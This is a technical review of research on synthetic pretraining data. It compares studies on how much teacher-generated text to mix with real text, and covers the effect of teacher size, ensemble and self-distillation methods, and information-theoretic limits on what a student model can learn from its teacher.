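| 0% | 21.4 | 24.3 | 41.7% | 33.7% |
| 25% | 22.3 | 25.9 | 40.7% | 33.6% |
| 50% | 23.9 | 27.6 | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 27.0 | 30.7 | 41.2% | 32.8% |
| 100% | 49.3 | 46.1 | 40.3% | 32.7% |

Average perplexity rose each time the share of real text was reduced, but most of the increase came from removing the last quarter. With 25% real text, average perplexity was only about 4% higher than with all real text, and it improved slightly on two collections of scientific papers. The worst result was on proceedings of the European Parliament, where perplexity rose from 31 to 130 without real text.

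The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence of the decline, although Zhu and colleagues read them as confirming it. The standard errors they report for the larger model are about 1 to 1.5 points per task, or roughly half a point for the six-task average, so a drop of one point could easily be chance. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, both models did best when trained on synthetic text alone.

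To explain the rise in perplexity, Zhu and colleagues used another model, Llama-3-8B, to measure how predictable each document was. Real documents had perplexities from 1 to over 100, while nearly all the synthetic ones fell below 14. The synthetic text also overused certain pairs of words. Selecting the synthetic documents whose word frequencies best matched real text did not help. These results fit the idea that the teacher leaves out rare content, but low perplexity alone does not show this, because clear and tidy writing is also easy to predict.

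The conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Cosmopedia resembles their textbook-style text much more than their rephrasings, and the models of Zhu and colleagues were near the bottom of the size range that Kang and colleagues tested. For small models and textbook-style text, Kang and colleagues also found that the best share of such text was close to zero.

The results still differ at larger scales, where a one-third share of textbooks helped the 1-billion-parameter models of Kang and colleagues. The difference in real text may be one reason. Dolma already contains many of the kinds of writing in the Pile, so replacing it with textbooks removes a lot of relevant text. Unfiltered web pages prepare a model less well for the same test, which leaves more room for improvement. Repetition is probably a minor factor. Cosmopedia has only about 25 billion tokens,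 so the runs with shares of 75% and 100% must have used much of it more than once.

### Editing tokens in real text

Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the real documents and changing a few tokens in them. In a single pass over each document, Llama-3-8B assigns a probability to every token, given the text before it. If the actual token's probability is at least 99%, the method resamples it from the model's eight most likely candidates. The aim is to vary the parts of the text that are easy to predict and leave the rare content alone.

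Editing the text produced modest gains. A 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 6 billion edited tokens averaged 33.1% on eight tasks, against 32.8% with the original text. When Zhu and colleagues continued training an existing model on biomedical text, it scored 40.9% with the edited version and 38.8% with the original. With the larger Llama-3-8B as the student, the difference was only 0.4 points. Gains in fine-tuning, a short final stage of training on specific tasks, were all below half a point.

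It is surprising that the method has any effect. When the model gives a token a probability of 99% or more, drawing again returns the same token at least 99% of the time. In the biomedical text, only 27% of tokens had a probability of even 90% or more, so the procedure as described should change fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000. Yet an example in the paper shows a whole phrase replaced by a shorter one, which this procedure would hardly ever produce. The edits may therefore have been more extensive than described, or the larger gains may partly be noise.

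Zhu and colleagues also prove that in linear regression, if each model edits some of the data for the next, the error never exceeds twice that of the first model. But the proof keeps the accumulated changes small by assuming that no example changes more than once, however many rounds there are.

### Why benchmarks favor higher shares

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, by a team at Hugging Face, reports the most detailed published comparison of mixing ratios. The team used small teachers to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, FAQs and math problems. They mixed this text with FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web pages, to train students with 1.2 billion parameters. The average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 15.1 when 10% of the mixture was teacher-generated to 16.8 at 60%, and stayed within 0.1 of that up to 90%.

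The paper compares these scores with 13.8, the result for a different real dataset, DCLM. But the real text in the sweep came from FineWeb-HQ, which scored 11.8 by itself. Relative to 11.8, the first 10% of synthetic text added 3.3 points, and raising the share to 60% added only another 1.7. The differences between 60% and 90% are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Training only on teacher-generated text usually gave worse results than mixing in some real text. With another teacher, tutorials scored 12.3 alone and 14.3 in an equal mixture with real text. The other formats showed the same pattern, except for mathematical problems, which scored almost as well alone (15.2) as in the mixture (15.3).

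These shares are about twice the 30% reported by Kang and colleagues. One likely reason is that the studies used different measures. Many of the synthetic documents contain questions and answers, as the benchmarks do. The largest gain was on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where the score rose from 34.5 with FineWeb-HQ alone to 61.3 with half the text turned into tables. The Hugging Face team acknowledges that a match in format can raise scores without making the data better in general. It also reports lower scores on commonsense tests such as HellaSwag, where the table mixture scored 7.7 and DCLM 9.3. However, FineWeb-HQ alone scored 7.5, so this deficit came from the choice of real text.

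The choice of real text can matter as much as adding synthetic text. The scores of the real datasets ranged from 8.8 for low-quality FineWeb pages to 13.8 for DCLM, a gap as large as the full gain from synthetic text in the sweep. A developer who finds that synthetic text greatly improves on a weak baseline could perhaps have got much of that gain by choosing better real text.

DatologyAI (2025), in *BeyondWeb*, compared rephrasing with fresh real text directly. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. Its students had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens:

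| Training text | Average accuracy on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion real tokens, used once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion real tokens and 10 billion tokens of rephrasings of the same text | 49.2% |

The rephrasings helped the student more than 10 billion additional real tokens did, even though they came from documents it already had. This is hard to explain if text is useful only for the facts it contains. Rephrasing low-quality web pages also worked fairly well, with the student reaching 48.6% accuracy when the real half of the mixture was high-quality.

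For larger models, *BeyondWeb* used a fixed synthetic share of 40%. A student with 8 billion parameters reached 63.7% accuracy after 180 billion tokens, compared with 56.6% when trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset. The rephrasings started from better pages than RedPajama's, so the gap overstates the effect of rephrasing. DatologyAI also tested Cosmopedia at a 40% share, and accuracy rose to 58.6%. Cosmopedia had raised perplexity in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, so the same synthetic text can appear harmful or helpful depending on the real text, the model size and the test.

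In the longer runs, the gains from question-and-answer text in a single style leveled off, while more varied rephrasings kept their advantage. A share that works well for 20 billion tokens of one style may therefore be too high for a trillion.

### Small teachers can be enough

In all three of these studies, larger teachers stopped producing better training text beyond a fairly small size. Kang and colleagues had Llama-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same web pages. They then trained 1-billion-parameter students on 5 billion tokens, of which up to 20% were synthetic. The 8-billion-parameter teacher was consistently better than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion-parameter teacher was no better than the 8-billion one for question-and-answer text and consistently worse for encyclopedic text.

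DatologyAI found that increasing the teacher's size from 1 to 3 billion parameters raised student accuracy from 47.3% to 48.8%, while a further increase to 8 billion raised it only to 49.2%. In the Hugging Face experiments, 1 billion parameters were generally enough. Students of a 27-billion-parameter teacher scored 14.8, compared with 15.3 for students of a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. The team repeated this test with students of up to 6.2 billion parameters and again found no consistent benefit from larger teachers. However, one complicated prompt, which asked the teacher to plan before rewriting, worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

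Rephrasing requires little knowledge because the source page supplies the facts. Variety seems to matter more. When the Hugging Face team asked a Qwen 3 model for mathematical problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, wrote more varied text but got only 57% of its equations right, compared with 79% for Qwen 3. Even so, students trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.6 across the four formats, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. However, students this small can do very little arithmetic, so wrong equations might do more harm to stronger students.

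None of these tests covers textbooks written from a short prompt, where the teacher has to supply the facts. A small teacher could be a much worse choice for that task.

Using a small teacher can greatly reduce the compute needed to generate training text. The Hugging Face team used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, spread over 100 GPUs. An earlier project used a 70-billion-parameter teacher and needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens.

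### What developers disclose

Developers' mixtures show what they judged to work at full scale, though they rarely publish the alternatives they rejected. Microsoft's Phi models are an early example of heavy reliance on synthetic text. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the dataset for phi-1.5 had about 27 billion tokens. Only 6 billion of these, all code, were real, so about 78% of the unique data was synthetic.

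For phi-4, *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives shares of the tokens processed in training:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |

The synthetic share was therefore at least 55%, and code and other acquired text made up another 30%. Among the original web pages, the rewritten pages and the other synthetic text, synthetic text was less than a third of the unique tokens but almost four-fifths of those processed. After trying different allocations, the developers settled on about 5 passes through the rewritten pages, almost 14 through the other synthetic text, and barely more than one through the original web pages.

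Later reports often give the amount of synthetic text but not enough detail to work out its share of the training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion that DatologyAI prepared. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. If all the synthetic text entered the mixture once, it made up about 40% of the mixture.

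About 2 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset are rephrased text. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) come from Nvidia's wider Nemotron collection, but that collection mixes real and synthetic text, so the synthetic share can't be worked out from this figure. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it, but doesn't give their proportions of rephrased text.

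In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia describes training on a further 100 billion tokens, 10% of which were real and synthetic text in Indian languages. Higher shares improved the results further, but with diminishing returns, and the company describes 10% as a practical choice. The figure is not a measured optimum, nor is it the synthetic share of the model's full training data.

Even a very large collection of real text can run short of good text. The two models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) were each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones. When the developers filtered strictly, they repeated their best data too often, so they accepted more web pages, including lower-quality ones, and rephrased text on a large scale.

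Results from short training runs do not always hold in longer ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) divides its training data into natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic text, and counts rewritten web pages as semi-synthetic. It reports that some methods of adding data, including adding extra versions of factual text, helped in continued training of an existing model but not in much longer runs from scratch.

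At the other extreme, *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on a synthetic corpus called SYNTH, which started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The models have 56 to 600 million parameters, plus one with 13 billion, of which only 1 billion are active at a time. They follow instructions and reason without a separate fine-tuning stage, so training only on synthetic data can produce a usable model, though not necessarily the best one. In the Hugging Face comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0, below FineWeb-HQ and DCLM, but those benchmarks do not test instruction following, which is one of the corpus's main purposes.

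The table lists the controlled comparisons. "M" and "B" stand for millions and billions.

| Study | Synthetic type | Scale | Comparison | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Rephrased web pages | 128M to 1.3B parameters, up to 300B tokens | C4; perplexity and tasks | 50% and 100% tied on general tasks |
| Kang and colleagues | Rephrased web pages | 100M to 3B parameters, up to 200B tokens | Unfiltered web pages; loss | About 30% reported, but absent from the listed grid |
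| Kang and colleagues | Textbook-style | 100M to 3B parameters, up to 200B tokens | Unfiltered web pages; loss | Often below 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |
| Zhu and colleagues | Textbooks, blog posts and stories | 124M and 237M parameters, 50B tokens | Dolma; perplexity and tasks | 0% for perplexity; unclear for tasks |
| *BeyondWeb* | Varied rephrasings | 1B to 8B parameters, 20B to 1,000B tokens | RedPajama; tasks | Not tested; used 40% and 50% |
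| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | Tables, tutorials, questions and mathematical problems | 1.2B parameters, 21B tokens | FineWeb-HQ and DCLM; tasks | 60% to 80%, with 90% about as good |

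## Ensemble and same-size teachers when real text is scarce

Synthetic tokens take the place of fresh real ones when real text is plentiful, but when it is scarce, they usually replace another pass over text the student has already seen. Repeated text helps the student much less than fresh text does, so a teacher can be useful even if it learned everything from the student's own data and is worse than the best model a developer could train without it.

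### Why repeated text loses value

On its first pass through a document, a model learns many things that apply to other documents, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a recipe or news story. It also learns details specific to that document, such as its exact wording. With each further pass, less general material is left to learn, and more of the improvement on the training text comes from memorization. Eventually the model becomes too confident in what it has memorized, and its loss on new text rises.

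Repeated text loses value slowly at first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, cite earlier findings that four passes over a dataset are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, while returns diminish rapidly after about 40. In their own experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 53.57% on question-answering tests when trained twice on 200 billion tokens and 53.65% when trained once on 400 billion.

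The best number of passes also depends on the model's size. Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 200 million tokens of web text and found that 16 passes were best for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but only 8 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion, probably because larger models memorize more easily. Even the smaller models needed unusually strong weight decay, a setting that limits memorization by keeping the parameters small, to benefit from 16 passes. The 300-million-parameter model did best after 8 passes with the customary weight decay, but could benefit from 16 when the weight decay was 16 times as strong.

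The best share of synthetic text can depend on how much real text is available, even when the quality of the synthetic text stays the same. Suppose that each further pass over the real text is worth 10% less than the one before, and that a synthetic token is always worth 40% as much as a fresh real one. The ninth pass is worth 43% as much as the first and the tenth 39%, so a developer gets the most value by going through the real text nine times and spending the rest of the training budget on synthetic text. If the budget is 20 times the size of the real dataset, the best synthetic share is 55%. With twice as much real text and the same budget, it is 10%, and with four times as much, it is zero.

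### An ensemble of eight models and its student

In their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues studied how good a model can get when the amount of real text is fixed and computing power is unlimited. They first looked for the strongest model without a teacher, adjusting the learning rate, the number of passes over the text and the weight decay until changing any one of them no longer helped. Their best 300-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.57. Larger models did better, but the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 as model size increases.

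Ensembles got below that limit. The researchers trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text and averaged their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They estimated that an ensemble with unlimited members would reach a loss of 3.27, while a single member had a loss of 3.71. The benefit of adding members shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*K*, so the loss of an ensemble of *K* models is about

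$$3.27 + \frac{0.44}{K}$$

For eight members this gives 3.325, and the measured loss was 3.32.

A single member of this ensemble is clearly worse than the best ordinary model. The members were deliberately trained with twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay, so each one overfitted more. But they start from different random values and see the text in different orders, so they make different mistakes, many of which cancel in the average.

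An ensemble of eight takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, so Kim and colleagues distilled it into a single model. They sampled about 10 billion tokens from the ensemble without any prompt and trained a 300-million-parameter student from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original real text. The student reached a loss of 3.36, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model. Its loss was also below the estimated minimum for a single model of any size trained without a teacher.

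The students learned more from text that the eight members generated separately than from text generated with their averaged logits. This may be because averaging favors tokens that are likely under every member, which removes each member's peculiarities and some of the text's variety.

Ensembles also worked in a more practical test, where the researchers continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison favors the ensemble because the larger run used older training settings. Reducing the batch size alone had raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The ensemble's score is also for the ensemble itself, not for a student trained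 on its output.

### The best ratios in tokens

Kim and colleagues repeated the distillation with a single 300-million-parameter teacher, and this student reached 3.43. They tuned the ratio of real to synthetic batches separately for the two kinds of teacher:

| | Same-size teacher (1:3) | Ensemble teacher (1:9) |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens processed | 3.3 billion (16 passes) | 3.3 billion (16 passes) |
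| Synthetic tokens processed | 10.0 billion (about 1 pass) | 30.1 billion (about 3 passes) |
| Total | 13.4 billion | 33.4 billion |
| Synthetic share | 75% | 90% |
| Synthetic part of the unique data | 98% | 98% |

Both cases use the same amount of unique data, so the difference comes entirely from how long the student could usefully train on it. The researchers suggest that the ensemble's text supports a higher ratio because it is more diverse. Both students did best with the customary weight decay, a sixteenth of what the best ordinary model needed. The synthetic text itself seems to prevent much of the overfitting that would otherwise require strong weight decay.

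For the same-size teacher, the ratio seems to matter little within a wide range. A ratio of 1:1 gave a loss of 3.437, compared with 3.43 at 1:3. The loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across repeated runs of the ordinary model, so this difference could easily be chance.

These gains take a lot of computing power. Each ensemble member trained on about 6.7 billion tokens, and training eight members and then the student took about 87 billion, 26 times as many as the best ordinary model used. With a single teacher, the total is about six times as many. Neither figure includes the computation needed to generate the text. However, an ordinary model of this size would not have benefited from the extra computation, because further passes over the real text made it worse.

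### Two baselines for self-distillation

Kim and colleagues tested whether the student needs any real text by training two students of the same teacher on 6.7 billion tokens each. One trained on an even mix of real and synthetic text, and the other trained on only synthetic text, with no repetition.

| Model | Validation loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.7103 | 1 in 41 |
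| Student trained on synthetic text alone | 4.0693 | 1 in 59 |
| Student trained on a 1:1 mixture | 3.4373 | 1 in 31 |
| Best ordinary model | 3.57 | 1 in 36 |

The student trained without real text did much worse than its teacher because it made the teacher's errors and added its own. Even with unlimited teacher text and perfect training, it would only have matched the teacher's loss of 3.71.

The student trained on the mixture beat its teacher by 0.27. But the teacher was one of the overfitted ensemble members, and a developer who wanted one good model would not have trained it that way. The student beat the best ordinary model, a stronger baseline, by 0.13, which is still more than ten times the usual variation between runs.

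Using the best ordinary model as the teacher made no real difference. Its own loss was 0.14 lower, but its student reached 3.44, which was no better. This suggests that validation loss is a poor guide to choosing a teacher, at least among models of the same size trained on the same text.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the teacher's text cannot contain information about the world that the real text lacks. The student must therefore be learning something from the real text that it would not learn through ordinary training.

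### The multi-view explanation

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose an explanation of what ordinary training misses. They start by observing that there is often more than one way to recognize the same thing. For example, you can recognize a car by its wheels or its headlights.

Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats, and each class has two features that identify it, such as wheels and headlights for cars. In 80% of the pictures both features are visible, and in the other 20% only one is. During training, the network quickly learns one feature for each class, and which one it learns depends on its random starting values. It can then classify 90% of the training pictures: all those with both features, and half of those with only one. Pictures it classifies correctly with confidence have almost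 no further effect on its parameters. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn the second feature of each class, so it memorizes those pictures by their incidental details. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 90% on new ones.

A second network with different starting values may learn headlights instead. If μ is the share of pictures that show only one feature, a single network misses half of them, so its error is μ/2. Two networks both miss a quarter of these pictures, so averaging their outputs reduces the error to about μ/4. The error quickly approaches zero as more networks are added.

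On this account, the teacher's probabilities also teach the student features that it might not learn from the labels. Some cars have headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes. The label is only "car", but an ensemble that has learned to detect cats' eyes also gives "cat" a small probability. The student can match that probability only by learning to recognize cats' eyes, even if it can already classify every training picture without them.

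The same reasoning applies to a teacher the same size as the student. The student learns some features because of its own random starting values and learns the teacher's features by imitating it, so it becomes, in effect, an ensemble of two in a single model. For a simple type of network, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single model's error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, and that self-distillation reduces it to at most 0.26μ. A large enough ensemble and its student both have an error of at most 0.01μ.

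Their experiments on images support this. With one standard network on CIFAR-100, single models averaged 76.4% accuracy and an ensemble of ten reached 81.1%. A student distilled from the ensemble reached 79.0%, and a self-distilled student reached 78.1%. When the researchers trained the ten networks jointly, as one large model, accuracy was only 73.2%, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. Kim and colleagues found a similar result with language models, where ten models trained jointly had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single model.

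The benefit of an ensemble also depends on the structure of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ensembles hardly improved accuracy on artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, where there are no separate features to find.

Language plausibly has this structure, since a reader can often guess the next word from the sentence's grammar, its topic or something mentioned a page earlier. But the proof is about two-layer image classifiers, and its students are trained on the teacher's probabilities for real images. The language-model students were trained only on text the teacher had written, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

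The language-model results allow two rough checks of whether self-distillation amounts to an ensemble of two. If it does, the student should have about the same loss as two averaged models. The formula above gives a loss of 3.49 for two of the overfitted models, and a similar calculation gives about 3.46 for two of the best ordinary models. The student's loss of 3.43 is slightly better than either, so something else may also be helping, perhaps the protection against overfitting.

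The second check is more informative. If self-distillation only helps a model learn features that an ensemble would learn anyway, it should not improve a large ensemble. In experiments published in 2026, Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would level off at 3.32 for ensembles of self-distilled models and at 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary models.

### Megadocuments from an outside generator

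In the 2026 experiments, an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rephrased real documents for a student with 300 million parameters.

Developers normally shuffle rephrasings into the training data as if they were unrelated documents. Kim and colleagues tried keeping them together in what they call megadocuments, which they made in two ways. "Stitching" joins all the rephrasings of a document end to end, with the original last. The "latent thoughts" method splits the original into pieces and inserts generated passages between them that supply the reasoning and background knowledge leading from the text so far to what follows.

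The table shows the best settings with 32 generated texts per document. Data efficiency is how many times larger the real dataset would have to be to reach the same loss without synthetic text.

| Method | Passes through the real stream | Mixing fraction | Synthetic share | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rephrasings | 16 | 0.75 | about 71% | 1.48 |
| Stitched rephrasings | 32 | 0.90 | about 85% | 1.64 |
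| Latent thoughts | 32 | 0.90 | about 82% | 1.80 |

The synthetic stream includes copies of real documents, which makes the true synthetic share lower than the mixing fraction and hides a trend. For shuffled rephrasings, the best mixing fraction was 0.75 with both 2 and 32 rephrasings per document. But with only 2, the original makes up almost half of the "synthetic" stream, so the true synthetic share at the best mix rose from about 40% to 71% as the number of rephrasings grew.

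For megadocuments, the researchers tried no values above 0.90 and 32 passes, so the true optimum could be higher. These runs were five times as long as the best run with shuffled rephrasings. The student saw each real document about 47 times with stitching and about 56 times with latent thoughts, counting the copies in the synthetic stream. Without synthetic text, that much repetition would have done serious harm. When Kim and colleagues trained on megadocuments with the best settings for shuffled rephrasings, the advantage remained but no longer grew with the number of generated texts. That growth therefore seems to come from being able to train for longer.

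The gains from megadocuments followed the same pattern on documents of at most 621 tokens, so they were not limited to long texts. On three question-answering benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 5% with shuffled rephrasings, 6% with stitching and 9% with latent thoughts.

By the same data-efficiency formula, the 2025 self-distillation result is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much real text, and the result for the ensemble's student is equivalent to about 1.8 times as much. These figures nearly match those for shuffled rephrasings and latent thoughts, though the datasets differ slightly, so the match may be partly luck. Still, for a single student, the outside generator with 8 billion parameters did no better than an ensemble of small models trained only on the student's own text.

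The outside generator's advantage over self-distillation appears when a developer combines each with ensembling. Ensembles of models trained with any of the three kinds of generated text leveled off at a loss at least 0.12 lower than ensembles of ordinary models, whereas self-distillation did not improve on ensembling alone. So the models must learn something from rephrased text that they do not learn from each other.

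### Is the gain just distillation from a larger model?

That "something" could simply be knowledge from Llama's own training data. Kim and colleagues used an outside generator because a model trained on 200 million tokens cannot follow an instruction to rephrase a page, but they argue on several grounds that the gain is not just distillation.

A student with 1.5 billion parameters gained at least 0.06 more than the small one from each method, although the researchers tuned it less thoroughly. If rephrasing helped only because the student was so much weaker than the generator, the benefit should shrink as the student improves. The result is useful evidence against that explanation, but it does not settle the question, because the larger student was still much weaker than the generator and a larger model may also be better at absorbing outside knowledge.

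They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on articles totaling 1.3 million tokens and then answered questions about them. Repeating the articles raised its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings raised it by 16.6%. No stronger model was involved, so the gain cannot have come from distilling one. But the model had already learned to read and write from a vast amount of other text. Rephrasings by a version with 1 billion parameters helped little and sometimes did harm.

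Finally, they point out that generators above a moderate size don't produce better rephrasings, which would be odd if the student were mainly learning the generator's knowledge. They think rephrasing is more like blurring or cropping a photograph, which helps image models without adding information.

Together, these arguments make it likely that much of the gain would remain without outside knowledge, provided the generator had enough training text to become competent. Testing this directly would require a generator trained on the same data as the student.

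### A generator trained on the same data

Yang and colleagues ran such a test with 3-billion-parameter models. Their method uses relationships between documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. Ordinary pretraining treats the two as unrelated.

They first trained a model on the real text in the usual way. Next they searched the same text for pairs of similar documents and continued training the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. They then used this model to generate new documents from real ones. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together. An outside model with 600 million parameters wrote none of the text, but it helped find the similar pairs, so the experiment was not completely isolated from other data.

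The new documents differ from their sources in more than wording. Given a forum post reviewing coffeehouses in San Diego, the generator produced an essay about espresso machines and an article comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator has to infer what two related documents have in common, which a model does not have to do when it processes one document at a time.

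In the smaller experiment, the baseline model trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, repeated 20 times to reach a total of 200 billion. It averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with synthetic text added 2.3 points. Replacing all of it with fresh real text added 5.5 points, so the synthetic text gave about 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real data.

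The larger experiment used 50 billion real tokens and a training budget of a trillion tokens. Synthetic text added 0.8 points, against 1.7 for the model with far more real text. It helped much less with predicting web text, lowering perplexity by 0.02 from a baseline of 4.51, while the additional real text lowered it by 0.12. By that measure, the synthetic text closed only a sixth of the gap, compared with about half in the smaller experiment. *Continually self-improving AI*, a dissertation that extends this work to a 6-billion-parameter model, reports that the method closes up to 60% of the gap.

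These gains may be somewhat overstated. The training budgets match only for the final model, but the method also requires a full training run for the generator, which must then generate billions of tokens. Yang and colleagues also kept the same training settings throughout. The 2025 experiments showed how much a model trained on repeated data can gain from stronger weight decay, so a better-tuned baseline might have reduced the advantage.

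An automated check found factual mistakes in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, where the generator had more real text to learn from. The rate for real documents was 1.8%. Even the text with more errors was useful, because the alternative was to train on the same real documents for a thirteenth or fourteenth time.

### Similar numbers of passes, very different shares

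To find the best amount of synthetic text, Yang and colleagues tried five amounts in the smaller experiment, from none to 100 billion tokens, and three in the larger one, from none to 250 billion.

The best shares, including the 25% that *Continually self-improving AI* gives for its model with 6 billion parameters, are far below the 75% and 90% in the 2025 experiments of Kim and colleagues. The number of passes over the real text, however, is similar in all of them:

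| Student and real text | Training length, as a multiple of the real text | Passes over the real text | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters, 0.2 billion tokens, same-size teacher | 64 | 16 | 75% |
| 300 million parameters, 0.2 billion tokens, ensemble teacher | 160 | 16 | 90% |
| 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 20 | 12.5 | 37.5% |
| 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 20 | 17.5 | 12.5% |
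| 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 20 | 15 | 25% |

In each case the students did best with roughly 12 to 18 passes over the real text, and synthetic text filled the rest of the run. Kim and colleagues had no limit on the length of training, so the synthetic portion was very large. Yang and colleagues stopped training at 20 times the size of the real dataset, so they could use little synthetic text even if more would have helped.

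The smaller differences also fit the 2025 experiments, in which larger models could use fewer passes and larger datasets could use more, even without a teacher. Here the model with 6 billion parameters did best with fewer passes than the one with 3 billion, and so with a higher synthetic share. The model with 3 billion parameters used more passes when it had 50 billion real tokens than when it had 10 billion. All these experiments tried only a few settings, and the megadocument runs show that some kinds of synthetic text make many more passes worthwhile. But a developer reusing one of these results would probably do better to copy the number of passes than the synthetic share, because the share depends heavily on the length of the training run.

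## When a student can match or exceed its teacher

Students often beat their teachers, sometimes without seeing a single correct label from anyone else. A student that trains only on its teacher's output can still end up worse, because it copies the teacher's mistakes and adds some of its own. This happened when Kim and colleagues trained a same-size student without real text. A theorem shows that a student with no other source of information can't gain any that its teacher lacks, but the student can still perform better than the teacher.

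### The data processing inequality

The theorem is the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let *X* be whatever the developer wants a model to learn about the world, *D* the training data and *Z* the trained model. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) measures how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If training uses no information about *X* except what is in *D*, then

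$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

The proof uses two ways to calculate how much the data *D* and the model *Z* together reveal about *X*. If we count the data first, the total is *I*(*X*; *D*), because the model came from the data alone and adds nothing. If we count the model first, the total is *I*(*X*; *Z*) plus whatever the data adds, which cannot be negative. So *I*(*X*; *Z*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*; *D*). Random choices during training don't change this, because random numbers contain no information about the world.

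By the same reasoning, a student trained only on a teacher's text cannot have more information about the world than the teacher has. If the teacher has never seen a certain person's birthday, the student cannot learn it from the teacher's text. Li and colleagues go further and say that collapse is the predicted outcome when models keep training on their own output. The inequality alone doesn't imply collapse, because it allows the information to stay the same forever. The losses come from finite samples and imperfect training.

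If something else, *S*, also influences training, the limit rises:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

*S* could be a set of real documents, the student's earlier pretraining or a program that tests whether generated code runs. The extra term is the information about the world that *S* provides and *D* does not contain. A student trained on a mixture of synthetic and real data can therefore learn information that its teacher lacks.

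Mutual information also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. A 600-digit product of two primes determines those primes, so by this measure writing them down adds nothing, even though they are new knowledge to anyone without enormous computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing model that reached superhuman strength from the rules alone. The rules and the training method are short, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss. By this measure, a teacher can create information by doing long computations and giving the student the results to train on, although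 Finzi and colleagues warn that the extracted structure may not be useful for a particular task.

Finally, a student can exceed a teacher that uses its information badly. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer to any question 70% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. A student that sees enough replies to each question and always picks the most common one will be right every time. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the right answer was already the teacher's most probable answer to each question.

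### When errors cancel

Several teachers can help a student in the same way, even if each one always repeats its own mistakes. Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of the questions and exactly two on 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such teachers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the teachers all make the same mistakes. It hurts if their mistakes are independent but each is right less than half the time. For example, if three teachers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

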